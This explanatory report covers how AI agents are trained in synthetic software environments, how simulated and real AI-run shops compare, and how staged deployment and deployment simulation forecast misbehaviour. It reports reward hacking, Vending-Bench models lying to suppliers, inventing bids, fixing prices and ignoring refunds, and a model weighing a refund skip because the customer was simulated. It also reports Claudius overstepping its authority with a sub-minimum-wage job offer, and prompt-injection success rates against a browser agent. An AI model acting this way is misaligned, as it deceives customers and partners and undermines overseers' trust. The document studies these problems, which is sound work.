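A half-trained language-model agent on a live shop or booking system would repeatedly cancel the wrong orders and email strangers, so developers train agents in synthetic environments instead. These systems are already programs, so they should be easier to simulate than a car, but the agent's developers rarely have the original code. They therefore build imitations and fill them with invented customers and orders.

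Besides damage, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), lists cost and privacy as reasons to avoid training agents on live services, and points out that nobody can reproduce the same situation twice in a live service. Agents that learn on real tools also spend most of their training time waiting for replies, according to *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Many sites block agents too. Barber and Denain report in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI that Amazon blocks most agents.

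Apple's researchers ran into several of these problems on the live web, so in *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) they replay recorded browsing sessions offline. A recording cannot respond to an action that nobody took during recording, so they add generated websites for tasks that change something on the site. They also run more than 200 virtual desktops at once, each of which can crash and restart without stopping the training.

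### A refund request in a cloned shop

In Barber and Denain's description, the *environment* is the set of actions an agent can take, together with the software that determines their effects. A *task* is an instruction to achieve something in that environment, and a *grader* is the program or model that scores the attempt.

Suppose a cloned shop has a database of customers, orders and refunds. Order 1042 contains headphones for $40 and a case for $10. The agent has tools to look up an order, refund an item, cancel an order and delete an account. In the task, a customer wants a refund for the headphones but is keeping the case.

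1. The system loads a fresh copy of the database.
2. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool with the order number, the item and the amount.
3. The tool's code adds a refund of $40 to the database and marks the headphones as returned.
4. When the agent stops, the grader inspects the final database and gives a score.
5. The system throws the copy away, so the next attempt starts from the same state.

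The score depends on how much of the database the grader inspects:

| What the agent did | Whole database must match the correct one | Only the refund record must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Refunded the headphones | 1 | 1 |
| Refunded the headphones and deleted the customer's account | 0 | 1 |
| Gave up without changing anything | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted the account and refunded nothing | 0 | 0 |

AutoForge compares the whole database with the correct final state, which it finds by running a reference sequence of tool calls in advance. The agent can make different calls, because several sequences may lead to the same result. This grader detects the deleted account in the second row, which the narrower one misses. But both graders score an agent that gives up the same as one that deletes the account and refunds nothing.

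### Generating a thousand environments

Researchers at the software company Snowflake and the University of North Carolina released Agent World Model in February 2026. They had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments, starting from little more than the names of 100 popular websites (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*).

1. GPT-5 invents scenarios such as an online shop or a clinic's appointment system. A filter keeps those that need a database and removes near-duplicates.
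2. For each scenario it writes ten tasks that an agent can complete through tools, without clicking on a page. The tasks assume that the user has already logged in.
3. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with sample records. The average environment has about 18 tables and 129 records.
4. It specifies the tools and then writes the code for them. The average is 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of Python.
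5. For each task it writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt.

The system runs each component as soon as GPT-5 has written it. If the code crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. This check does not catch code that runs but does the wrong thing.

Many errors of the second kind remained. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 reported at least one bug in 74 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83. Most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, such as a missing value. The models estimated that bugs made 12% to 14% of the tasks impossible, compared with about half of those in EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 environments.

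### How the agent learns

Wang and colleagues trained the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open language model. They used 526 of the environments to save computing power. In each training step, the agent made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 1,024 separate copies of the software ran in parallel.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward R has the advantage

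A = (R − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage A, and less likely if A is negative. If 4 of the 16 attempts earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0, the advantage is about 1.73 for each success and about −0.58 for each failure. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

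The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure. A badly formed tool call ends the attempt at once with a reward of −1. GPT-5 decides whether the agent completed the task, using a transcript of the attempt and the output of the program that compares the databases.

The transcript and the database both provided useful evidence. In one case, a tool-calling error misled an agent into duplicating an event and adding a session to the duplicate. The later calls worked, so a judge that saw only the transcript could have accepted the attempt, but the database showed that the intended event hadn't changed. In another case, the agent had done its job although the database looked the same before and after, so a grader that checked only the database would have failed it. The 8-billion-parameter agent did better on all three benchmarks when trained with the combined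 grader than with either part alone.

This grader is still somewhat inconsistent. When GPT-5.1 judged 100 attempts five times each, its verdict changed on 9 of them. A grader can also be consistently wrong, and repeating the judgement would not reveal that.

### Three benchmarks, and a retest

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter agent's results in per cent. In the second row, GPT-5 simulated the environments instead of running their code.

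| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3 | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Environments played by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.1 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Of these benchmarks, only MCP-Universe relies on real services. It connects agents to maps, financial data and web search, but Wang and colleagues left out its tasks that require access to someone's GitHub or Notion account. τ²-bench is a simulation, like its predecessor τ-bench, and adds a phone company to τ-bench's shop and airline. BFCLv3 mostly checks whether a model writes the right function call. The results therefore provide very little evidence of what the agent would do to real records.

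The gain on MCP-Universe is also small enough that it could be due to chance. The percentages correspond to roughly 12 and 20 successes in about 180 tasks, and more than half of the extra successes were in financial analysis.

The largest gain was on BFCLv3, but a later test casts doubt on it. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, retested the trained agent on the next version of the benchmark. The agent scored 40.0%, and the original Qwen3 scored 40.4%. On τ²-bench, the trained agent still outperformed the original, scoring 34.4% compared with 26.2%.

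The most likely explanation is how Wang and colleagues ran their tests. They made every model call tools through a special wrapper, which the trained agent had practised with and the original model had not. With the wrapper, the original model scored 60% on one group of simple function calls and the trained agent scored 80%. In Dong and colleagues' test, both models scored 90% on the corresponding group. Much of the apparent improvement probably came from familiarity with the wrapper, which would also explain why the gain on BFCLv3 shrank from 27 percentage points on the simplest tasks to 1 point on the hardest.

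### Other ways to build the software

| Project | Starting material | Environments | Condition for full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | 1,000 | A language model accepts the attempt after a database check |
| Agent-World | Tool descriptions, product documents and web data | 1,978 | The attempt meets every criterion or passes a checking program |
| AutoForge | Tool descriptions | 10 | The final database matches the reference exactly |
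| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Task categories and web data | 1,827 | The answer passes a checking program |

Dong and colleagues objected that purely invented environments often don't match how real services work. Their system searches the web for real data on each topic, builds a database from it and writes tools to read and change it. It keeps a tool that passes more than half of its tests, which is a low bar. To create a task, the system may walk at random through a graph of tools that feed into one another, run that sequence of tools and write a request the sequence would satisfy. A solver attempts every task five times, and the system keeps the tasks solved at least twice.

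The 8-billion-parameter Agent-World agent scored 51.4% on the newer version of BFCL, compared with 40.0% for the Agent World Model agent. On MCP-Mark, which includes file and database work, it scored 8.9% against 2.4%. But the Agent-World agent first learned from 40,000 examples generated by a stronger ByteDance model, so its higher scores can't be attributed to better environments alone. Agent-World's τ²-bench results are harder to use because the paper gives both 50.5% and 65.4% for the same larger model.

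AutoForge also trains its agent to deal with customers played by a language model. These customers sometimes invent details or leave out something the agent needs, and the agent would then score zero because of the customer's mistake. Cai and colleagues therefore have another model find such attempts and exclude them from training. On τ²-bench's phone-company tasks, their agent succeeded 76.3% of the time, compared with 26.3% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. On the airline tasks, the difference was only 4 percentage points.

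The best-documented suite behind a large commercial model is DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a program that gathers data, writes tools, and creates a task with a solution and a checker. The program makes the task harder step by step, revising the solution or the checker until the solution passes. One example task is to plan a three-day trip in which the hotel's price limits spending on meals and tickets. A plan that satisfies all the conditions is hard to find but easy to check.

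These synthetic environments supplied 4,417 tasks, about 5% of the agent tasks that DeepSeek lists. For most of the others, the agent used real search engines and real code repositories. DeepSeek could use these because searching the web changes little, and a copy of a code repository is easy to make and discard.

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a tool simulator that keeps track of state between calls, alongside real execution for programming tasks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) says that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and similar models have released neither their synthetic data nor enough detail about how they made it.

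The number of training environments matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training the smallest agent on ten environments made it much worse, 100 made it substantially better, and 526 improved it further. Dong and colleagues found that the average score across four kinds of task rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with nearly 2,000, though the gains slowed after 500. The pattern resembles domain randomization for robots. An agent can memorize the quirks of ten environments, but with hundreds it has to learn something more general.

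### Consistent code or flexible imitation

A language model can also simulate the whole environment. In DreamGym, a 2025 system, a model reasons about each action and predicts the next state and the reward, so nobody has to program the environment. This makes it easy to add tools that would be difficult to code, such as a simulated courier who answers questions in free text.

The weakness of simulating software with a language model is that its replies can be inconsistent. A simulated shop may confirm a refund and then, two calls later, list the same order as unrefunded. If 2% of replies contradict something earlier, an attempt with ten calls has an 18% chance of at least one contradiction.

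Generated code is often wrong too, but it is usually wrong in the same way every time. Under GRPO, if a bug blocks the refund in all 16 attempts, the advantages are all zero and the attempts are wasted. But if an imitated shop allows the refund in only some attempts, training reinforces whatever the successful attempts happened to do. Consistent bugs can still cause harm if an agent learns to exploit them, as the simulated robots learned to slide along walls.

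Wang and colleagues compared environments written in code with environments simulated by GPT-5, using the same tasks and tools. Agents trained in the code environments did better at all three model sizes and on all three benchmarks, although the smallest difference amounted to about one task. The code environments were also faster, because simulation requires a call to a large model for every action.

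Agents can still learn a great deal from imitated environments. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 60 on τ²-bench for a model whose tool-use training used only simulated data and no dedicated reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses both approaches. Its developers generate executable environments, but they also collect descriptions of real tools, check that each tool returns usable data, and have a language model imitate the tools during training. AutoForge instead uses code for the records and a language model for the customer. This seems sensible, because a shop's records have to stay consistent, while its customers have to be able to say almost anything.

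### Prices

Barber and Denain based their account of the industry, which appeared by early February 2026, on answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies, nine in calls and nine in writing. The sample is small and anonymous, and some respondents sell environments, so the prices are rough.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
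| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The website price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the Slack price from a single interviewee. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. That is still far less than the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost in 2026. Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year, so some of these prices may already be out of date.

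Most of the money goes on tasks and computing. If a $20,000 website supports 200 tasks at $1,000 each, the tasks cost ten times as much as the website. The start-up Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which would add $480,000. A cheap task with a faulty grader can therefore waste more money on computing than it saves on the price of the task.

By comparison, a hundred of Agent World Model's environments cost about $57 in GPT-5 fees, with no people checking each one. A $300,000 copy of Slack presumably reproduces far more of the real product, but no published test shows how much better an agent learns from it.

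### Bugs and graders that agents can fool

Paying for an environment doesn't guarantee a good one. One researcher told Barber and Denain that everyone's approach is to "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they let a language model write the site with little checking.

Interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task. In programming tasks, agents have found the solution by looking at later versions of the code. In the cloned shop, if the grader checks only for a $40 refund, an agent that can write to the database could pass by recording the refund there without sending the customer any money. DeepSeek guards against a related problem by requiring its reference solutions to work only through the tools.

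When a task is hard, even a few successful cheats can have a large effect on training. Developers often want tasks that the agent solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, since it learns nothing if it never succeeds. Suppose that in 100 attempts, two solve the task honestly and three pass the grader by cheating. Three of the five rewarded attempts are then cheats, so training makes cheating more common. Barber and Denain say that models cheat less than they used to, but that graders still need many rounds of correction.

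Li and colleagues find in their survey that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure how closely it matches the real system. A cloned online shop can have no bugs and still behave unlike any real shop.

### When failure costs nothing

All these suites reward an agent for completing the request. Their published descriptions give the number of environments, tools and tasks, but not how many tasks penalise harmful side effects. In AutoForge, an agent that completes the request still fails if it makes a stray change to the database, so every task discourages side effects to some extent. In Agent World Model, whether a stray change is penalised depends on whether the checking program or the judge detects it. In DeepSeek's trip-planning example, the agent has little opportunity to cause side effects, because 14 of the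 15 tools only read data and the last one submits the plan.

The penalty for damage is also no larger than the penalty for giving up. AutoForge's lowest reward is 0. Agent World Model's goes down to −1, but only for breaking the rules for calling tools, so a misplaced bracket lowers the reward more than deleting a customer's records does. On about a quarter of the training tasks, Wang and colleagues' agents never succeeded. Any damage they did in those attempts could not have lowered their reward below that of a harmless failure.

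This teaches an agent to gamble. Suppose it is stuck and can either stop, for a reward of 0, or try a risky shortcut that succeeds with probability p and otherwise destroys data. If destroying data also earns 0, the shortcut is worth p on average and is always better than stopping, even when p is 1%. If destroying data costs L points instead, stopping is better when

p − (1 − p) × L < 0, or L > p / (1 − p).

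L has to be more than 1 if a shortcut works half the time, and more than 9 (nine times the reward for success) if it works 90% of the time.

OpenAI trained its robot hand with a penalty of this kind for dropping the cube, which gave the policy an incentive to hold on to it. Developers lose nothing when an agent fails in simulation, but the agent has no incentive to become careful unless failure lowers its reward.

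Task selection adds to the problem. Agent-World and DeepSeek keep only tasks that a model has completed, because impossible ones provide no training signal under GRPO. This also tends to remove requests that an agent should refuse or hand to a person. Agent World Model goes further by penalizing an agent that lists the available tools and then uses none of them. Its 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of BFCLv3 that tests whether a model refrains from calling unsuitable tools. Wang and colleagues think the reward for correct tool calls was the likely cause.

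Every task in Agent World Model starts after login, so its agents get no training in what they are allowed to access. The paper acknowledges that an over-eager agent could read private data or make irreversible changes. It calls for training in access control, tests with malicious inputs and human oversight before anyone uses such agents in production.

A penalty for damage would be easier to add in synthetic software than on a robot, because a program can list every record that changed and compare the list with the changes the task required. But the penalty would cover only damage that shows up in the copied database. If the cloned shop has no email system, an agent can't learn there that emailing a customer's details to a stranger is worse than failing to send the customer's refund.

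## A simulated shop and a real one: software agents among real people

Researchers rarely see a software agent do the same job in simulation and in reality. The closest comparison comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Its Vending-Bench test has a language model run a simulated vending-machine business, and in Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had one of Anthropic's Claude models run a real one.

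### A simulated year of trading

In the first version of Vending-Bench, released in February 2025, the model started with $500. It had to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Language models wrote the suppliers' replies, and an equation calculated sales from each item's price, the weather and the day of the week.

Suppose the equation makes sales of a drink fall by 15% when its price rises by 10%. If the machine sells 100 cans a week at $2 and each can costs $1, it earns $100. At $2.20 it sells 85 cans and earns $102. The model can learn this by changing the price and watching the sales, but the equation doesn't simulate customers asking for discounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended the simulated version with about $2,200 in cash and stock on average, against $844 for the one person who tried the task.

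Each run of Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over five runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
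| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |

The first two results come from Futurism and the others from the September 2026 leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and even GPT-6 Astra made only a quarter of that. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is much smaller than either margin, so their order means little.

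The balance also doesn't show how the model made the money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors but behaved better, so a shop owner choosing a model by balance would have passed it over. It still fixed prices with competitors, though less often, and Andon Labs found no deception. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later Claude model lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored refunds while setting what was then the record.

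### The fridge in Anthropic's office

The first real shop, in 2025, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered Slack messages from customers, who were Anthropic employees.

Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. An employee questioned the staff discount, since nearly every customer was staff. Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes but was offering them again within days. However, it refused requests for dangerous items and for instructions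 on making harmful substances.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. The business spread to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

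Another addition was a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It was also careless with figures. One message gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

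### What the real businesses added

The employees treated the shop partly as a game. One asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted this and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the actual job of chief executive. A simulator would include tricks like these only if its designer had thought of them in advance, whereas a person can invent one in a few minutes.

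Real customers can also make an agent too suspicious. Andon Labs later opened a café in Stockholm under an AI manager, described in *Vending-Bench*, a talk by the company's co-founder (Petersson, 2026). The first manager, Google's Gemini, gave a customer a 99% discount. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, was much harder to manipulate, but it turned down an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in exchange for a free item. Petersson thought that offer might have been worth accepting.

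The agent made mistakes with physical stock that a bank balance would show only as a small loss. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches.

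The staff were a safeguard in that case, but an agent can also harm them. When someone reported thefts from the office fridge, Claudius tried to hire the person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An employee had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

A real business also has a reputation that outlasts any one sale. The baristas put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent can cheat a customer on the last day without hurting its score, because the score is final before anyone can stop buying. A real shop has no last day known in advance, and its customers talk to each other.

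### Why the pair is not a controlled comparison

Nobody can calculate the sim-to-real gap, G, from these results, because the simulated and real businesses differed in their prompts, tools, products and human help. Vending-Bench 2 also averages five runs of a fixed length, whereas each real shop has run only once. Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, so its two phases have no clear boundary, and the improvement between them cannot be credited to the newer models alone.

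Anthropic says the shop's finances improved partly because employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. To test Claudius against new adversaries, the company handed it over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get free goods.

The real shop was also partly simulated. In the first phase, Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. From 31 March to 1 April 2025, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods. Anthropic does not know what caused this, but mentions that some of the set-up was deceptive and that Claudius had discovered this.

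The café comparison has a similar weakness. Gemini lost 6,000 (Petersson does not give the currency) in a few months, and GPT-5.5 seemed to do better. But Gemini had managed the café while newspapers were writing about it, so the two models faced different demand.

### Copying a real shop into a simulation

Andon Labs now tries to combine simulation with real-world operation. It lets an agent run a real business, copies the agent's whole history up to some point, and continues from there in simulation. Researchers can then repeat one decision many times, which they cannot do with a real customer.

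The company used this after Gemini, which was running an internet radio station, played a listener's request for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. It replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time, though a model that refuses 25 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

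The copies are also much less likely to be recognised as simulations, especially in the first few turns, according to Petersson. Recognition can make a test hard to interpret. In Vending-Bench, Fable considered skipping a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt, but it might have refunded a real customer. After the first few turns of a copy, the customers are simulated again and the business may seem less realistic, so the method suits single decisions better than a month of trading.

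Records from a real business also have gaps. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that they were the best ones because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. A simulation built from these records would have the same gap, and someone would have to invent the customers who might come at 8 p.m.

### One request in four languages

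Some gaps between test and use are easier to measure, because a researcher can change one thing and keep the rest. The multilingual study from the first section, which Liu and colleagues cite, changed only the language of the user's request. The error rates for five models were:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |
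| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-5 was second worst in English but best in Chinese. A developer who used the English results to choose a model for Chinese-speaking customers would have picked Granite, which had an error rate of 40.5% in Chinese. All five models did better in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is much rarer online, so unfamiliarity with the language cannot be the whole explanation.

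This gap is fairly easy to narrow because the correct action is the same in every language. If a customer asks for a refund on headphones in Chinese, the agent should make the same tool call as it would for the English request. Developers can translate thousands of training tasks and keep the old graders. The usual fault is an untranslated value in the tool call, so they can also have the tool reject such values and return a clear error message.

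Liu and colleagues propose varying other faults in the same way, including typos, timeouts, replies cut off halfway and extra tools with duplicate names. As with domain randomization for robots, this prepares an agent only for the kinds of fault that someone included.

### Simulated customers against human ones

In two 2026 studies of τ-bench, the customer-service test, people replaced the simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people play the customers and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative. They wrote in a uniform style and seldom became vague or frustrated, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

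*Lost in Simulation* recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with human customers, simulated ones overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest. These errors can cancel out. If a test overstates success by 8 points on half its tasks and understates it by 8 on the other half, its average error is zero even though it is wrong about every task. The simulated customers were also less accurate stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for speakers of standard American English, so a test that relies on them could hide poor service to those groups.

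Even the human customers were acting out a scenario with none of their own money at stake, so they had little reason to look for a way to cheat the agent. These studies measure how real people phrase things, lose patience and make mistakes, but they probably understate the difference that bargaining and deceit would make.

### When customers learn from the agent

An agent that handles discount requests badly gets more of them, which isn't true of typos. Suppose that in testing, 5% of simulated customers ask for a discount they don't deserve and the agent grants a fifth of these requests, so 1% of sales go wrong. After release, one customer finds a wording that works and posts it in the office chat. Soon half the customers use it and the agent, unchanged since it passed the test, grants 60% of the requests, so 30% of sales go wrong.

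The transition probabilities were fixed in the decision process from the first section, but here they depend on the agent's policy, because customers respond to what the agent did for others. Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that past data are a poor guide to a new policy if people change their behaviour in response to it.

Developers can simulate some of this by training a second model to exploit the agent. In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several agents compete and can undercut or make deals with one another. They often formed price cartels, but how language models treat one another doesn't show what a bored employee will try. Li and colleagues find that existing environments are poorly suited to settings with several agents. A list of known tricks is still worth training on, but it goes out of date much faster than a list of typos because people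 keep finding new tricks.

Some people adapt to the agent in good faith. Customers may learn to put the order number first, which makes the agent's job easier than it was in testing. Staff may come to rely on the agent and stop checking its orders.

### Releasing a software agent in stages

Since people adapt only after they meet the agent, developers need a way to release it without risking much. Driverless-car companies move from shadow mode to safety drivers to public service, and a software agent can follow a similar sequence. Take the refund agent from the cloned shop in the previous section:

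1. **Read-only access.** The agent looks up real orders and drafts a decision, but an employee handles the refund. The shop can compare the drafts with what its employees did. The agent can't send money anywhere, although it could still leak private data if its drafts went straight to customers.
2. **Confirmation.** The agent requests refunds, and the payment software holds each one until a person approves it. The person should see the actual amount and recipient rather than the agent's summary of them.
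3. **A small pilot.** The agent issues refunds alone, up to $50 each, for 200 customers. If the payment software enforces the limit and allows one refund per customer, the most the shop can lose is $10,000.
4. **Wider access.** The shop raises the limits gradually, keeps a log that lets it reverse mistakes, and goes back a stage when the model or its tools change.

The second stage depends on whether the reviewers pay attention. Someone who has approved 200 sensible refunds in a row may stop reading them. The shop can check by slipping in false requests. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, about one bad refund in ten would get through. Replacing the reviewers with another AI agent is cheaper, but Seymour Cash approved eight requests in nine, which is a reason for caution, particularly if both agents use the same model.

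For the third stage, the rule of three gives only a rough limit on the error rate, because it assumes that later customers will behave like earlier ones, which is no longer true once customers adapt to the agent. A pilot should therefore last long enough for customers to share what they have learned about the agent, and it should include some people assigned to try to cheat it.

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an agent that acts in a user's web browser, was tested and released in stages of this kind. In tests before release, the agent followed attackers' instructions hidden in web pages and emails in 23.6% of cases. New defences cut this to 11.2%, a rate that would still be alarming in a general release and is a good reason to have started small. Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, required users to confirm actions such as purchases, and opened the agent to more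 customers over the following months.

Andon Labs' vending machines were also a pilot, but a less formal one. By August 2025 the company had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Six models had served more than 500 users and sold over $14,000 of goods. The agents made the business decisions, while Andon Labs helped with ordering and restocking for a fee. At an average of $5 per sale, $14,000 would be about 2,800 sales, enough to reveal common failures but not a fraud that succeeds once in 10,000. In Anthropic's second phase, Claudius still had no payment interface, so a person had to check every purchase.

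The company has since given its agents much more authority. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop whose AI manager, Luna, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The agents running the shop and the café posted job advertisements and interviewed applicants by phone. When Claudius offered someone $10 an hour, it had no power to hire, and one remark from a colleague ended the matter. If an agent that can hire makes the same offer, a person needs to read the contract before the applicant signs it.

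## OpenAI's deployment simulation: predicting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations using a new model to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. The comparison provides unusually direct evidence on whether simulated safety results hold in real use.

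### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation starts from ordinary use, whereas developers often test a new model on prompts chosen for being difficult or likely to cause failures. If the model gives harmful answers to 10% of those prompts, that doesn't show how often it will do so in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless.

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
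2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour on the updated list, the researchers settle on a grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

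Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for the populations of Lisbon and Portugal, and then for Lisbon's share of the total. The simulation keeps GPT-5.2's first answer, deletes its second and has GPT-5.4 answer the second question instead. A grader then checks whether GPT-5.4 engages in "calculator hacking", one of the misbehaviours on OpenAI's list, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

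Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, its errors can't build up over many steps as they did in the coupling argument. But the earlier replies come from the old model, and the simulation stops before the user can react to the new one. If users learn over several messages how to persuade the new model to misbehave, as Claudius's customers did, the forecast will miss it. Williams and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

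### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and the rest were with three earlier GPT-5 models. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of the models' use.

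For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool returned. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The researchers later corrected two errors in the data for the rival methods, and both corrections made deployment simulation look worse by comparison.

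One of those alternatives is OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine kinds of harmful content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while the older test did so in 7 (54%).

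The difference is less certain than it looks, because the two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases. Deployment simulation was right in all five, but three of them concerned extremism, where the older test recorded no failures by any model and therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in nine of 10 cases and the older test in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4, since the team analysed the earlier releases in retrospect.

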